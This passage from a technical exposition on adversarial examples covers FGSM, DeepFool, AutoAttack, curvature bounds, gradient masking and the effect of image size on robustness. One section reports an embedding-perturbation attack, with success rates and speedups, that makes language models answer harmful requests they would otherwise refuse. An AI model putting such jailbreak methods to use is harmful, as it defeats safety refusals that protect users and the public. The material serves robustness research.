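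The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage. DeepFool computed a separate step size for each image, while the FGSM figures come from the smallest single ε that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified. That ε is larger than most of the images need, so using it for every image must account for some of the two- to threefold difference. The table doesn't show how much comes from a worse direction.

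They stopped at 90% because on some datasets FGSM never reached 100%, even with a very large ε. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen. The attacker moves along one fixed straight line through the image, and that line may never enter a region where the network gives another answer.

A fairer comparison would search for a separate ε for each image. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software library of attacks, does this by default with FGSM, and Nicolae and colleagues' library offers a similar search as an option. Foolbox also includes max-norm DeepFool. Because any of these searches can miss the smallest perturbation, Rauber and colleagues advise running as many attacks as possible on each image and keeping the smallest successful change.

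Croce and Hein later added random restarts to this kind of search. Once their attack has found an adversarial example, it can start again from a random point half as far from the original image, and may reach the boundary at a point closer to that image.

### Predicting the gradient without a backward pass

Most of these methods spend more computation than FGSM to get a stronger attack. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, go the other way and remove the backward pass. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Ciosek and colleagues fit a linear formula that estimates the input gradient from the hidden state h, and take a sign step with the estimate:

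$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(Ah + b).$$

They fit the matrix A and the vector b by linear regression on pairs of hidden states and gradients, recorded during ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of training inputs. The attack itself needs only a forward pass, which can stop at the intermediate layer that supplies h. In an idealized model of very wide networks, they prove that a linear formula gives the best possible estimate of the gradient from the hidden state. The proof does not apply to real networks, so the evidence that the method works on them has to come from experiments.

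They tested it on language models, not image classifiers. The input is a text prompt that the model has turned into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the attacker perturbs those numbers. An attack succeeds if the model answers a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. On requests from HarmBench, a public test set, the results for the model Qwen3-4B were:

| | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
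|---|---|---|
| Perturbations per second | 5.1 | 60.5 |
| Success rate | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Successful attacks per second | 0.65 | 4.11 |

The attacker makes about twelve times as many attempts, each roughly half as likely to work, so successful attacks per second rise by 532%. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate fell less, from 18.6% to 15.4%.

These speeds exclude the time needed to fit the formula. In one case that Ciosek and colleagues measured, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the attacker had to use the method on 1,280 to 2,113 inputs before it saved any time. A different model, objective or kind of prompt may require a new fit. With Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate of the FGSM version fell from 22.0% to 4.0% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

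Predicted gradients work poorly in repeated attacks. On Qwen3-4B, ten PGD steps succeeded 35.6% of the time with exact gradients but only 3.9% of the time with predicted gradients, less often than a single step. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the errors build up from step to step. The method is therefore useful for generating many adversarial examples quickly but poor for measuring robustness, because each perturbation it misses makes the network look safer than it is.

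### What robustness evaluations use now

Researchers no longer rely on FGSM alone to measure a network's adversarial robustness. They usually use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness.

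AutoAttack combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximizes the cross-entropy loss
- the same version of PGD aimed at chosen classes, with a loss built from a ratio of logit differences
- Croce and Hein's search for the smallest perturbation, also aimed at chosen classes
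- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients

This combination covers several ways a sign step can fail. Targeting chosen classes helps when the cross-entropy gradient favors the wrong competing class, and a gradient-free search still works when the gradient is uninformative. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein explain that attacks with similar overall success often succeed on different images, so the combination is stronger than its best single attack. They also fixed all the settings in advance, which keeps a defense's developer from accidentally choosing a weak configuration.

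Papers commonly report PGD results as well. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, test their CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 with PGD of 10 and 20 steps, PGD of 50 steps from 10 random starts, and AutoAttack. They don't report accuracy under FGSM at all. Here are their results for an ordinary network and for networks from three defensive training methods, called GAT, TRADES and PGD training:

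| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps, 10 starts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GAT | 81.64% | 54.78% | 53.30% | 47.96% |
| TRADES | 82.11% | 54.25% | 52.77% | 50.16% |
| PGD training | 81.53% | 52.99% | 51.82% | 48.33% |

Which defense looks best depends on the attack. GAT ranks first of the three defenses under both PGD tests but last under AutoAttack. Even with 500 steps per image, PGD missed successful perturbations on about 5% of the test images for GAT and 2.6% for TRADES.

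A fixed package can also miss weaknesses specific to one defense. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others, which advises researchers to design attacks for the particular defense, use several kinds of attack, and check that each has converged. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates robustness with ensembles of attacks that, like DeepFool, look for the smallest successful perturbation. A single such search gives an upper limit on each image's critical budget, so researchers can estimate accuracy at every budget instead of only at 8/255.

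## How far the linear prediction can be trusted

The gradient-sum criterion assumes that the gradient of the logit gap stays constant as the attacker changes the image. In a deep network the gradient changes, and the error depends on how much it changes between the original image and the edge of the budget. If we can put an upper bound on that change, we can replace the single estimate of the critical budget with a budget below which the image is safe and a larger one at which an attack is certain to work.

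### Allowing for curvature

Let G be the gradient sum of the gap g at the image x. Suppose that whenever the image moves by t in the max norm, the absolute changes in all the slopes add up to at most βt. Then β limits the curvature of the gap and is zero for a linear classifier.

Now let the attacker move in a straight line from x to x + δ, with no pixel changing by more than ε. At a fraction s of the way, the image has moved by at most sε, so the slopes have changed by at most βsε in total. Each slope acts on a pixel change of at most ε, so the linear prediction of how fast the gap changes is off by at most βsε². Adding up these errors from s = 0 to s = 1 gives βε²/2:

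$$\big|\,g(x+\delta) - g(x) - \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta\,\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2.$$

The right-hand side is a bound on the second-order remainder. In the linear prediction, the sign step lowers the gap by εG, and no other perturbation within the budget lowers it further. An attack is therefore certain to succeed if

$$\varepsilon G - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2 > g,$$

and impossible if

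$$\varepsilon G + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2 < g.$$

Take the gap of 0.3 and gradient sum of 6.5 from the four-pixel example, but suppose that the classifier is now curved, with β = 40:

| Budget | Predicted drop | Remainder, at most | Largest possible drop lies between | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.260 | 0.032 | 0.228 and 0.292 | impossible |
| 0.046 | 0.299 | 0.042 | 0.257 and 0.341 | undecided |
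| 0.050 | 0.325 | 0.050 | 0.275 and 0.375 | undecided |
| 0.056 | 0.364 | 0.063 | 0.301 and 0.427 | certain |

Solving the two conditions shows that the image is safe below about 0.041 and an attack is certain to work from about 0.056. The linear estimate, 0.046, lies between them. The width of the undecided range depends on how much the slopes can change on the way to the boundary. Here they can change by 40 × 0.046, or about 1.85 in total, which is 28% of the gradient sum. With β = 4 instead of 40, the range would shrink to 0.0455–0.0468.

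With too much curvature, no budget guarantees a successful attack. The guaranteed drop, εG − βε²/2, grows until ε reaches G/β and then shrinks, so it never exceeds G²/(2β). In the example, where β = 40, this maximum is about 0.53, but if β were above 70 it would be less than the gap of 0.3. FGSM always takes the largest step the budget allows, so it can go past G/β. With a budget of 0.3, its step guarantees a drop of only 0.15, which is less than the gap, although a step of 0.056 is certain to work. The attacker can still take the shorter step, so a larger budget never makes the image safer.

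Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive both budgets in closed form for any ℓp norm. For the max norm and a single rival, they are

$$\varepsilon_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2\beta g} - G}{\beta}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{certain}} = \frac{G - \sqrt{G^2 - 2\beta g}}{\beta}.$$

With several rival classes, each formula takes its smallest value over the rivals, and the second formula skips any rival for which 2βg exceeds G². Entesari and colleagues also prove that, if the curvature is small enough, the first formula certifies a larger budget than a limit on the network's steepness alone. In the example, we would know only that the gradient sum never exceeds 6.5 + 40ε. Setting ε equal to the gap divided by this bound gives a safe budget of 0.0375, compared with 0.041 from the first formula.

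β is hard to find. Nobody can compute the true maximum curvature of a deep network, so Entesari and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the weights, layer by layer. Such bounds are often far too high. Singla and Feizi developed an earlier certificate of this kind for Euclidean distance in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), and they warn that it becomes vacuous when the bound greatly exceeds the true curvature.

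The method can work well on a network whose training keeps the curvature low. Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on its curvature limit and tested it with a Euclidean budget of 36/255, or about 0.65 gray levels per entry if spread evenly over the image. The network classified 56.19% of the clean images correctly. The first formula certified 47.16% of the test images as correct and safe, and the second proved that attacks exist for another 6.45%. The network's accuracy under the worst perturbation must therefore lie between 47.16% and 49.74%. PGD reduced its accuracy to 48.46%, which narrows the range further. An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 61.89% of the clean images correctly, but none could be certified. All these experiments used the Euclidean norm, so they don't show how tight the max-norm formulas would be.

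### When the condition is exact in a ReLU network

β is finite only if the gradient changes gradually. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off and is constant otherwise. Images that share the same pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides, and the network is exactly a linear classifier within that region.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use this to work out when the linear estimate is exact. A hidden unit switches when its input crosses zero, so the distance to the switch has the same form as the critical budget. It is the absolute value of the unit's input divided by the gradient sum of that input. The smallest such distance over all hidden units is the distance from the image to the edge of its region. Two cases follow:

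- If the estimated critical budget is no larger than the distance to the edge, the estimate is exact. The decision boundary lies inside the region, where linearization involves no error, and nothing outside the region is closer.
- If the edge is closer, the estimate may be wrong in either direction. The distance to the edge is then only a lower limit on the critical budget.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section falls into the second case. Its gap was 0.05 + u + |v − 0.03|, where u and v are the changes to the pixels. Two ReLU units can produce the absolute value, and both switch at v = 0.03, so the edge of the region is 0.03 away. The estimated critical budget was 0.04, beyond that edge, so we can conclude only that no perturbation smaller than 0.03 works. The true critical budget was 0.05. If the units switched at v = 0.05 and the starting gap were still 0.08, the estimate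 of 0.04 would be exact.

In practice, the first case is rare for normally trained networks because their linear regions are small. Croce and colleagues found these regions too small to give meaningful guarantees, so they added a training penalty that pushes both the region edges and the decision boundary away from each training image. This let them compute the exact smallest perturbation for some of the test images, and for as many as 99% of them on one dataset. Pushing away only the decision boundary was not enough to prove good lower limits.

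The linear prediction can stay accurate across many regions if the slopes barely change from one region to the next. Only measurements on real networks can show how far it stays accurate.

### How soon real networks depart from it

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, made such measurements on image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A classifier's last layer converts the embedding into logits. They tested seven trained encoders, including the classifiers ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 without their last layers, and CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, each along a fixed direction by increasing amounts, and compared the movement of the embedding with the linear prediction.

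The size of a perturbation is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in gray levels. The departure scale is the smallest size at which either the average squared distance the embedding moves differs from the prediction by more than 10%, or the average cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted movement falls below 0.9. This is a strict test, since a 10% error in squared distance is only about a 5% error in distance.

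Along random directions, the median departure scale ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. The medians for the three classifiers were between 0.12 and 0.16. For comparison, rounding an image to 8 bits introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels. With a much looser tolerance of 50%, the medians rose to between 0.17 and 1.23 gray levels, still well below the usual attack budget of 8.

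The linear prediction fails at smaller perturbations in the directions where the encoder is most sensitive. Along the most sensitive direction, for every encoder, at least 90% of the images had a departure scale below 0.1 gray levels. When the perturbation was a little over one gray level, the embedding had moved only about 2% to 18% of the predicted distance. Along random directions, the embedding at first moved further than predicted, then fell short at larger perturbations. Attackers follow gradients, which are combinations of the sensitive directions, so the prediction probably fails at smaller perturbations during an attack than it does along random directions.

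Training shortens this range. The median departure scale fell from 13.2 gray levels to 0.12 for ConvNeXt-T, from 6.9 to 0.16 for ViT-S/16, and from 0.26 to 0.15 for ResNet-50. Training on attacked images does not extend the range very far. For ResNet-50 networks trained against max-norm attacks of 1, 2 and 4 gray levels, the medians were 0.46, 0.43 and 0.38, compared with 0.23 for a similar network without such training. Training against attacks of 8 gray levels lowered the median to 0.09.

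### What this means for a sign step

The criterion concerns the logit gap along the sign of its gradient, within a max-norm budget, whereas Szymkowiak and colleagues measured whole embeddings and Euclidean sizes. The linear prediction can be more or less accurate for a particular gap than for the embedding as a whole. They did not test FGSM, which appears only as a mark at one gray level for comparison. But they did measure two published methods along the methods' own steps, and both come closer to the criterion.

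The first is ODIN, which detects images unlike those a classifier trained on. Before scoring an image, it takes one small sign step that raises the probability of the top class. The second is the Euclidean version of DeepFool. The results cover four ImageNet classifiers:

| | ODIN | DeepFool, first step |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the step, in gray levels | 0.357 | 0.06 to 0.13 (median) |
| Median departure scale along the step | 0.015 to 0.13 | at most 0.04 |
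| Actual change in the score, as a share of the prediction (median) | 31% to 64% | 66% to 94% |
| Outcome | score moves the predicted way in at least 97.8% of images | label changes in 8.5% to 39.4% of images |

ODIN's result is the most relevant because it comes from a sign step. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000 before computing the softmax, which makes the log-probability of the top class almost exactly proportional to that class's lead, meaning its logit minus the average logit. The lead is similar to a logit gap, and its predicted change is the step size times its gradient sum. It nearly always changed in the predicted direction, but only by a third to two-thirds of the predicted amount. If a logit gap fell short by the same proportion, a step of this size could close only gaps a third to two-thirds as large as the criterion predicts. However, ODIN's step widens the lead and an attacker's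 step narrows it, so the shortfall may be different for an attack.

DeepFool's low success rate makes the linear prediction look less accurate than it is. The first step aims only 2% past the linearized boundary, so it fails unless the gap falls by at least 98% of the predicted amount. The median shortfalls of 6% to 34% are enough to leave the label unchanged, but they suggest that the estimated critical budget is usually only moderately too low. If the rest of the gap closed at the same average rate, the true budget would be roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times the estimate.

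The departure scale helps predict which first steps succeed. First steps no longer than the departure scale changed the label in 57% to 90% of images. Longer ones did so in 0.2% to 6.0% of images for three of the classifiers and 25.5% for ConvNeXt-T. DeepFool typically needed one step when the first step was no longer than the departure scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times that length. For ResNet-50 networks trained on Euclidean attacks, steps well within the departure scale changed the label in almost every image.

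### Average gradient size still tracks vulnerability

An earlier experiment is much more favorable to linearization. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose lemma gives the first-order rise in the loss, trained many small convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. They used six methods at various strengths: penalties on the ℓ1 or Euclidean norm of the loss gradient, training on one-step attacks in the max norm or the Euclidean norm, training on PGD attacks, and a penalty proposed by Hein and Andriushchenko. For each network they measured the average size of the loss gradient and the vulnerability, which is the share of images whose label an attack could change. The attack was PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 gray levels.

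Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted vulnerability against average gradient size and found that networks from all the training methods fell on nearly the same curve. Networks with larger gradients were more vulnerable. Penalizing the gradient also protected the networks against PGD about as well as training on PGD attacks did. The researchers conclude that adversarial examples arise mainly from large first-order effects.

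The budget in this experiment is several times larger than the departure scales that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured. The networks and images were different, which may explain part of the contrast, but the two results would be compatible even on the same network. An average over many images can be accurate when the predictions for single images are not. Here are four invented images, with a budget of 0.02:

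| Image | Estimated critical budget | True critical budget | Prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.012 | wrong label | wrong label |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.023 | wrong label | right label |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.017 | right label | wrong label |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.050 | right label | right label |

The criterion predicts a vulnerability of 50%, which matches the actual vulnerability only because its errors on images 2 and 3 cancel out.

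Errors in the same direction would not cancel, but they might not change which of two networks ranks as more robust. Suppose every attack achieves only half the predicted drop. The criterion then overstates every network's vulnerability, but a network with smaller gradients and similar gaps still ranks as more robust. The curve that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found requires only that vulnerability rise steadily with average gradient size, not that ε times the gradient sum equal the actual change for any image.

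The experiment also does not show which gradient measure matters, because the average ℓ1 and Euclidean norms were almost exactly proportional across these networks and either would have given a similar curve. It used the gradient of the loss, whose relation to errors can change during training. In related experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the cross-entropy on test images began to rise around the 40th pass through the training data, while the error rate on the same images was still falling. They warn against treating damage to the loss as equivalent to damage to accuracy. The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, so an average over the training set would make a network look safer than it is.

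### Ranking images by the logit gap alone

The opposite simplification is to ignore the gradient and keep only the gap. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, found that the gap alone is often enough to rank one network's images by vulnerability, if the network was trained against attacks. They call a network "margin-consistent" if images with larger logit gaps to the runner-up always have larger critical budgets. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for any attack budget, a cutoff on the gap can separate vulnerable images from robust ones without error.

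Real networks meet the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a range of robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated each test image's critical budget in the max norm using Croce and Hein's search for the smallest perturbation, then compared the ranking of images by critical budget with their ranking by logit gap. The correlation was strong for most of the networks, reaching 0.86. To check the estimates, they compared the share of images whose estimated critical budget was above 8/255 to the accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. On average, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

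The critical budget is roughly the gap divided by its gradient sum, so ranking images by their gaps gives the right order only if the gradient sum does not vary too much. Suppose two images have gaps of 1 and 3. With gradient sums of 20 and 30, their estimated critical budgets are 0.05 and 0.10, so the image with the larger gap also has the larger budget. If the second gradient sum were 90, that image's estimated budget would be 0.033, and ranking by gap would give the wrong order. The high correlations therefore suggest that, in these networks, differences in the gap affect the order more than differences in the gradient sum do.

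As noted earlier, multiplying all the logits by ten leaves robustness unchanged, so the gaps of different networks can't be compared. Margin consistency is unaffected because it compares images within one network. Turning the ranking into a budget still requires attacking some images to measure their critical budgets, then choosing a cutoff for the gap. After that, checking a new image takes only a forward pass. Ngnawé and colleagues also used the ranking to estimate a network's robust accuracy by attacking only a small part of the test set.

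Two large CIFAR-10 networks were clear exceptions. Both came from training methods designed to increase the distance to the decision boundary. Their gaps correlated more weakly with the critical budgets and were much worse for identifying vulnerable images. For such networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small model that uses the network's internal features to predict the distance to the boundary. For ordinary networks, ranking images by gap is of little use because nearly every image is vulnerable at the usual budgets.

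### When the gradient hides the danger

In the cases so far, the gradient described the network fairly well nearby, and the errors came from moving too far from the image. Under gradient masking, the gradient is uninformative even close to the image, so the criterion can be wrong by any amount.

Rounding is the simplest cause. Suppose the four-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Rounding leaves the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) unchanged, so the score is still 0.3. A very small change to any pixel has no effect, so every slope and the gradient sum are zero, and the criterion predicts that no budget will ever be enough. But moving every pixel by slightly more than 0.05 in the harmful direction changes the rounded image to (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the score falls to −0.35. The true critical budget is therefore about 0.05, only slightly more than the 0.046 needed without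 rounding.

The same thing happens in heavily quantized networks, which store their numbers with few bits. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that a rounding function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which makes these networks appear to resist gradient attacks. Attackers can instead compute the perturbation on a full-precision copy and apply it to the quantized network. According to the survey, these transferred attacks often have a higher success rate against quantized networks than against full-precision ones.

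A loss gradient can also vanish because the computed confidence rounds to 1. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in classifiers for ballot images, which often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 after training. Two of the network designs had loss gradients of zero during the attack. The attack worked again when it used a loss based on logit differences.

A gradient sum computed without part of the system describes a different classifier from the one that labels the images. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a filter modeled on the retina in front of three image classifiers and attacked them without computing gradients through the filter. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, the protected networks kept accuracies of between 44% and 68% on gray-scale CIFAR-10 images,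 while two simpler kinds of preprocessing left about 10%. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network and let the gradient pass through it, the gain in robustness disappeared under both FGSM and PGD. They conclude that the filter probably masks the true gradient.

Gradients can be masked even when they are large. The ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked with a random first step had larger gradients than its ordinary counterpart, but they predicted the loss poorly farther from the image. Training against one-step attacks can produce this form of masking. The sign step may then fail on an image that the criterion predicts, perhaps correctly, is vulnerable.

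Researchers can detect masking in several ways. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, reports comparable results after replacing the gradient of one compression model with random noise. This suggests that the real gradient carried little useful information and that the defense only appeared robust. Another warning sign is an attack that becomes less successful as its budget grows, since a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports this for a version of PGD on a third network design.

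A more direct check compares the gradient with measured changes. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense based on filtering images, moves each image a short distance η forwards and backwards along a random direction v of length 1, and computes the slope of the loss from the two results:

$$\frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

If the gradient is correct, the measured slope along v should be close to v·∇L(x). *DRIFT* tested this at distances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, with ten directions per image. It found typical mismatches of between 0.001 and 0.01 and concluded that its gradients were informative. These mismatches are reassuring only if they are relative errors. The median Euclidean norm of the gradient was 1.67, and the images had 150,528 entries, so the slope along a random direction is typically about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004, and an absolute error of 0.01 would be larger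 than that.

The check can also miss masking that begins beyond its longest step. For the classifier that rounds to tenths, a move of 0.01 changes nothing, so the measured slope is zero and matches the gradient. The zero gradient itself reveals the masking, which is why *DRIFT* also checks that the gradient norm is neither vanishing nor enormous. A more useful way to test the criterion for a particular image is to take the sign step for the logit gap at several sizes up to the budget and compare each actual drop with the predicted one. This takes one extra forward pass per size. It can't help with the rounding classifier, because the sign of a zero slope is zero and the image never moves. A step along the signs of the unrounded classifier's slopes would cause the misclassification at a size just past 0.05.

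## Image size and the claim that linearity causes the vulnerability

The gradient sum has one term per pixel, which suggests that larger images might be easier to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that nearly linear behavior is the main cause of adversarial examples, and that it is sufficient to cause them when there are enough inputs. Later work found that the effect of image size depends on how the network is initialized and trained, and that some linear classifiers with thousands of inputs have no adversarial examples.

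### Many invisible changes that add up

In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sign perturbation shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n, even though the perturbation's max norm stays at ε. With m = 0.001 and ε equal to one gray level, the shift is about 0.003 for an MNIST digit, 0.012 for a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.59 for the larger color image in the earlier comparison with random noise.

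Goodfellow and colleagues compare this vulnerability to accidental steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside a picture, except that here nobody hid the message on purpose. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even when the visible content of the picture is much stronger. They extend the argument to deep networks, which engineers design to be nearly linear so that they are easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear. Sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, but engineers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the steep, nearly linear range. Goodfellow and colleagues take the success of FGSM as further evidence that linearity causes the vulnerability.

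For larger images to be more vulnerable, the average weight must also not shrink as fast as the number of inputs grows, and the logit gap must not grow as fast as the shift.

### Why the gradient sum starts out proportional to √d

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who write d for the number of inputs, point out that the average weight does shrink. Before training, software normally draws a neuron's weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. This keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. A neuron connected to d pixels then has weights of typical size 1/√d, and their magnitudes add up to about d × 1/√d = √d. Here is how much the gradient sum grows under each assumption, relative to a 32-by-32 color image:

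| Pixels per edge | Inputs | Growth if the average weight is constant | Growth if weights shrink as 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 4 | 2 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 16 | 4 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 64 | 8 |

They prove that the same growth rate holds for deep ReLU networks at initialization, whatever their depth or width. The slope of a logit at a pixel is the sum, over all active paths from the pixel to the logit, of the product of the weights along each path. The weights into a unit with k inputs have a mean square of 2/k, and half the units are off on average, so each step multiplies a path's mean square contribution by 1/k. The number of paths is the product of the hidden layer widths, which cancels all these factors except the 1/d from the first layer. Each slope therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and the magnitudes of the d slopes add up to about √d.

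The proof assumes that:

- each hidden unit's ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights
- the units form layers, and no path crosses the same layer twice
- the weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated
- every pixel has the same pattern of paths to the output, which is exactly true of fully connected networks and nearly true of convolutional ones

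The proof does not cover residual connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers. Average pooling, which replaces a block of k values with their mean, also violates its assumptions, because the pooling weights are fixed at 1/k and smaller than the usual random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that average pooling should shrink the gradients. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that reduced the image size in other ways, but less robust than the theory predicted.

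At initialization, Euclidean attacks, like max-norm attacks, grow stronger as √d, where d is the number of pixels, if the average change per pixel stays the same. The Euclidean norm of a logit's gradient does not depend on d, but changing every pixel by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d.

The random weights are scaled to keep the typical size of the outputs constant, so the logit gaps should not grow with d at initialization. The estimated critical budget then shrinks as 1/√d. But an untrained network is not a useful classifier, and training could change how both the logit gaps and the critical budget depend on d.

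### Enlarging the same pictures

To see what happens after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, which adds no information. They trained a separate convolutional network for each image size and each strength of PGD training, all with the same number of parameters. In the networks for larger images, they spaced out the inputs to each convolution so that it covered a similar part of the picture at every size. They then attacked the networks with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a gray level.

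With ordinary training, the gradient sum of the loss, averaged over test images, still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on image size. Stronger PGD training flattened the trend and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the trend had nearly disappeared. Networks for different image sizes then had the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, as if PGD training had first shrunk each image to its original size.

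In a second experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used larger images that contained real extra detail. They built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet images, each 256 by 256 pixels, and downsampled them to make smaller versions. Vulnerability again rose with image size, but PGD training gave better trade-offs on the full-size images than on the smaller ones. A robustly trained network can therefore benefit from a larger image if the extra pixels carry information.

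On the training images, the gradient sums became independent of image size even without PGD training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks revert to their initial properties away from the images they trained on. Confidence could also explain part of the difference, because the loss gradient shrinks as the probability assigned to the correct class approaches 1, and that probability is usually very close to 1 on training images.

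### The score can grow too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument from εmn accounts for only the shift, although the score is also a sum over the inputs. If the image grows but the distributions of pixel values and weights do not change, the score and the shift grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant.

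One test of the effect of image size used linear classifiers to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST images, both at the original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. The perturbation that caused 99% of the digits to be misclassified had a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

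The four-pixel example shows when this objection holds and when it fails. The weights were (2, −1, 0.5, −3), the score was 0.3 and the gradient sum was 6.5. Suppose we duplicate every pixel, giving the classifier eight inputs. The score and the gradient sum both double if each copy keeps the original weight, and both stay the same if each copy gets half of it. The critical budget is about 0.046 in either case.

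Now start from the halved weights and, in every pair, add 2 to one copy's weight and subtract 2 from the other's. The pair for pixel 1 changes from (1, 1) to (3, −1), and the pair for pixel 4 from (−1.5, −1.5) to (0.5, −3.5). The two copies always have the same brightness in an unperturbed image, so the additions cancel and the score is still 0.3. But the magnitudes in each pair now add up to 4, which raises the gradient sum to 16:

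| Classifier | Inputs | Score | Gradient sum | Critical budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.046 |
| duplicated pixels, same weights | 8 | 0.6 | 13 | 0.046 |
| duplicated pixels, halved weights | 8 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.046 |
| halved weights, then +2 and −2 | 8 | 0.3 | 16 | 0.019 |

The last two classifiers give the same answer for every duplicated image, so testing them on ordinary images reveals no difference. An attacker can expose the difference by darkening one copy of a pixel and brightening the other.

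Ordinary training would not remove the extra weights. Gradient descent on a linear classifier changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value. The weights on two copies of a pixel therefore always change by the same amount, and any initial difference between them remains.

The enlarged CIFAR-10 images are the same example on a larger scale, since at 256 pixels per edge each original value appears 64 times. If a linear unit gives the 64 copies random weights, the magnitudes of the weights add up to 64 times a typical weight, but the weights themselves mostly cancel and sum to only about 8 times a typical weight. The unit's sensitivity to an attack therefore grows eight times as much as its response to the picture, as the √d rule predicts. Averaging the copies could have prevented this. Ordinary training did not produce networks that average them, but strong PGD training had much the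 same effect as averaging.

The extra inputs in a larger image make room for weights that have no effect on ordinary images but that an attacker can exploit. Random initialization creates such weights, and the training method determines how much of them remains, so image size alone does not determine the critical budget.

### Weight decay and batch normalization

If leftover weights cause the trend, weight decay should reduce it. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, including those that do not affect the classifier's output on the training images. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, using MNIST images enlarged to 56, 84 and 112 pixels per edge. With a linear classifier, suitable weight decay kept accuracy under attack between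 96% and 100% of its value at the original size.

They then used networks with two hidden layers, with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to mean zero and variance one within a batch of images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had used batch normalization in their CIFAR-10 networks. Here is the accuracy under repeated sign steps with a budget of 0.1, in units where the pixels have a standard deviation of 1:

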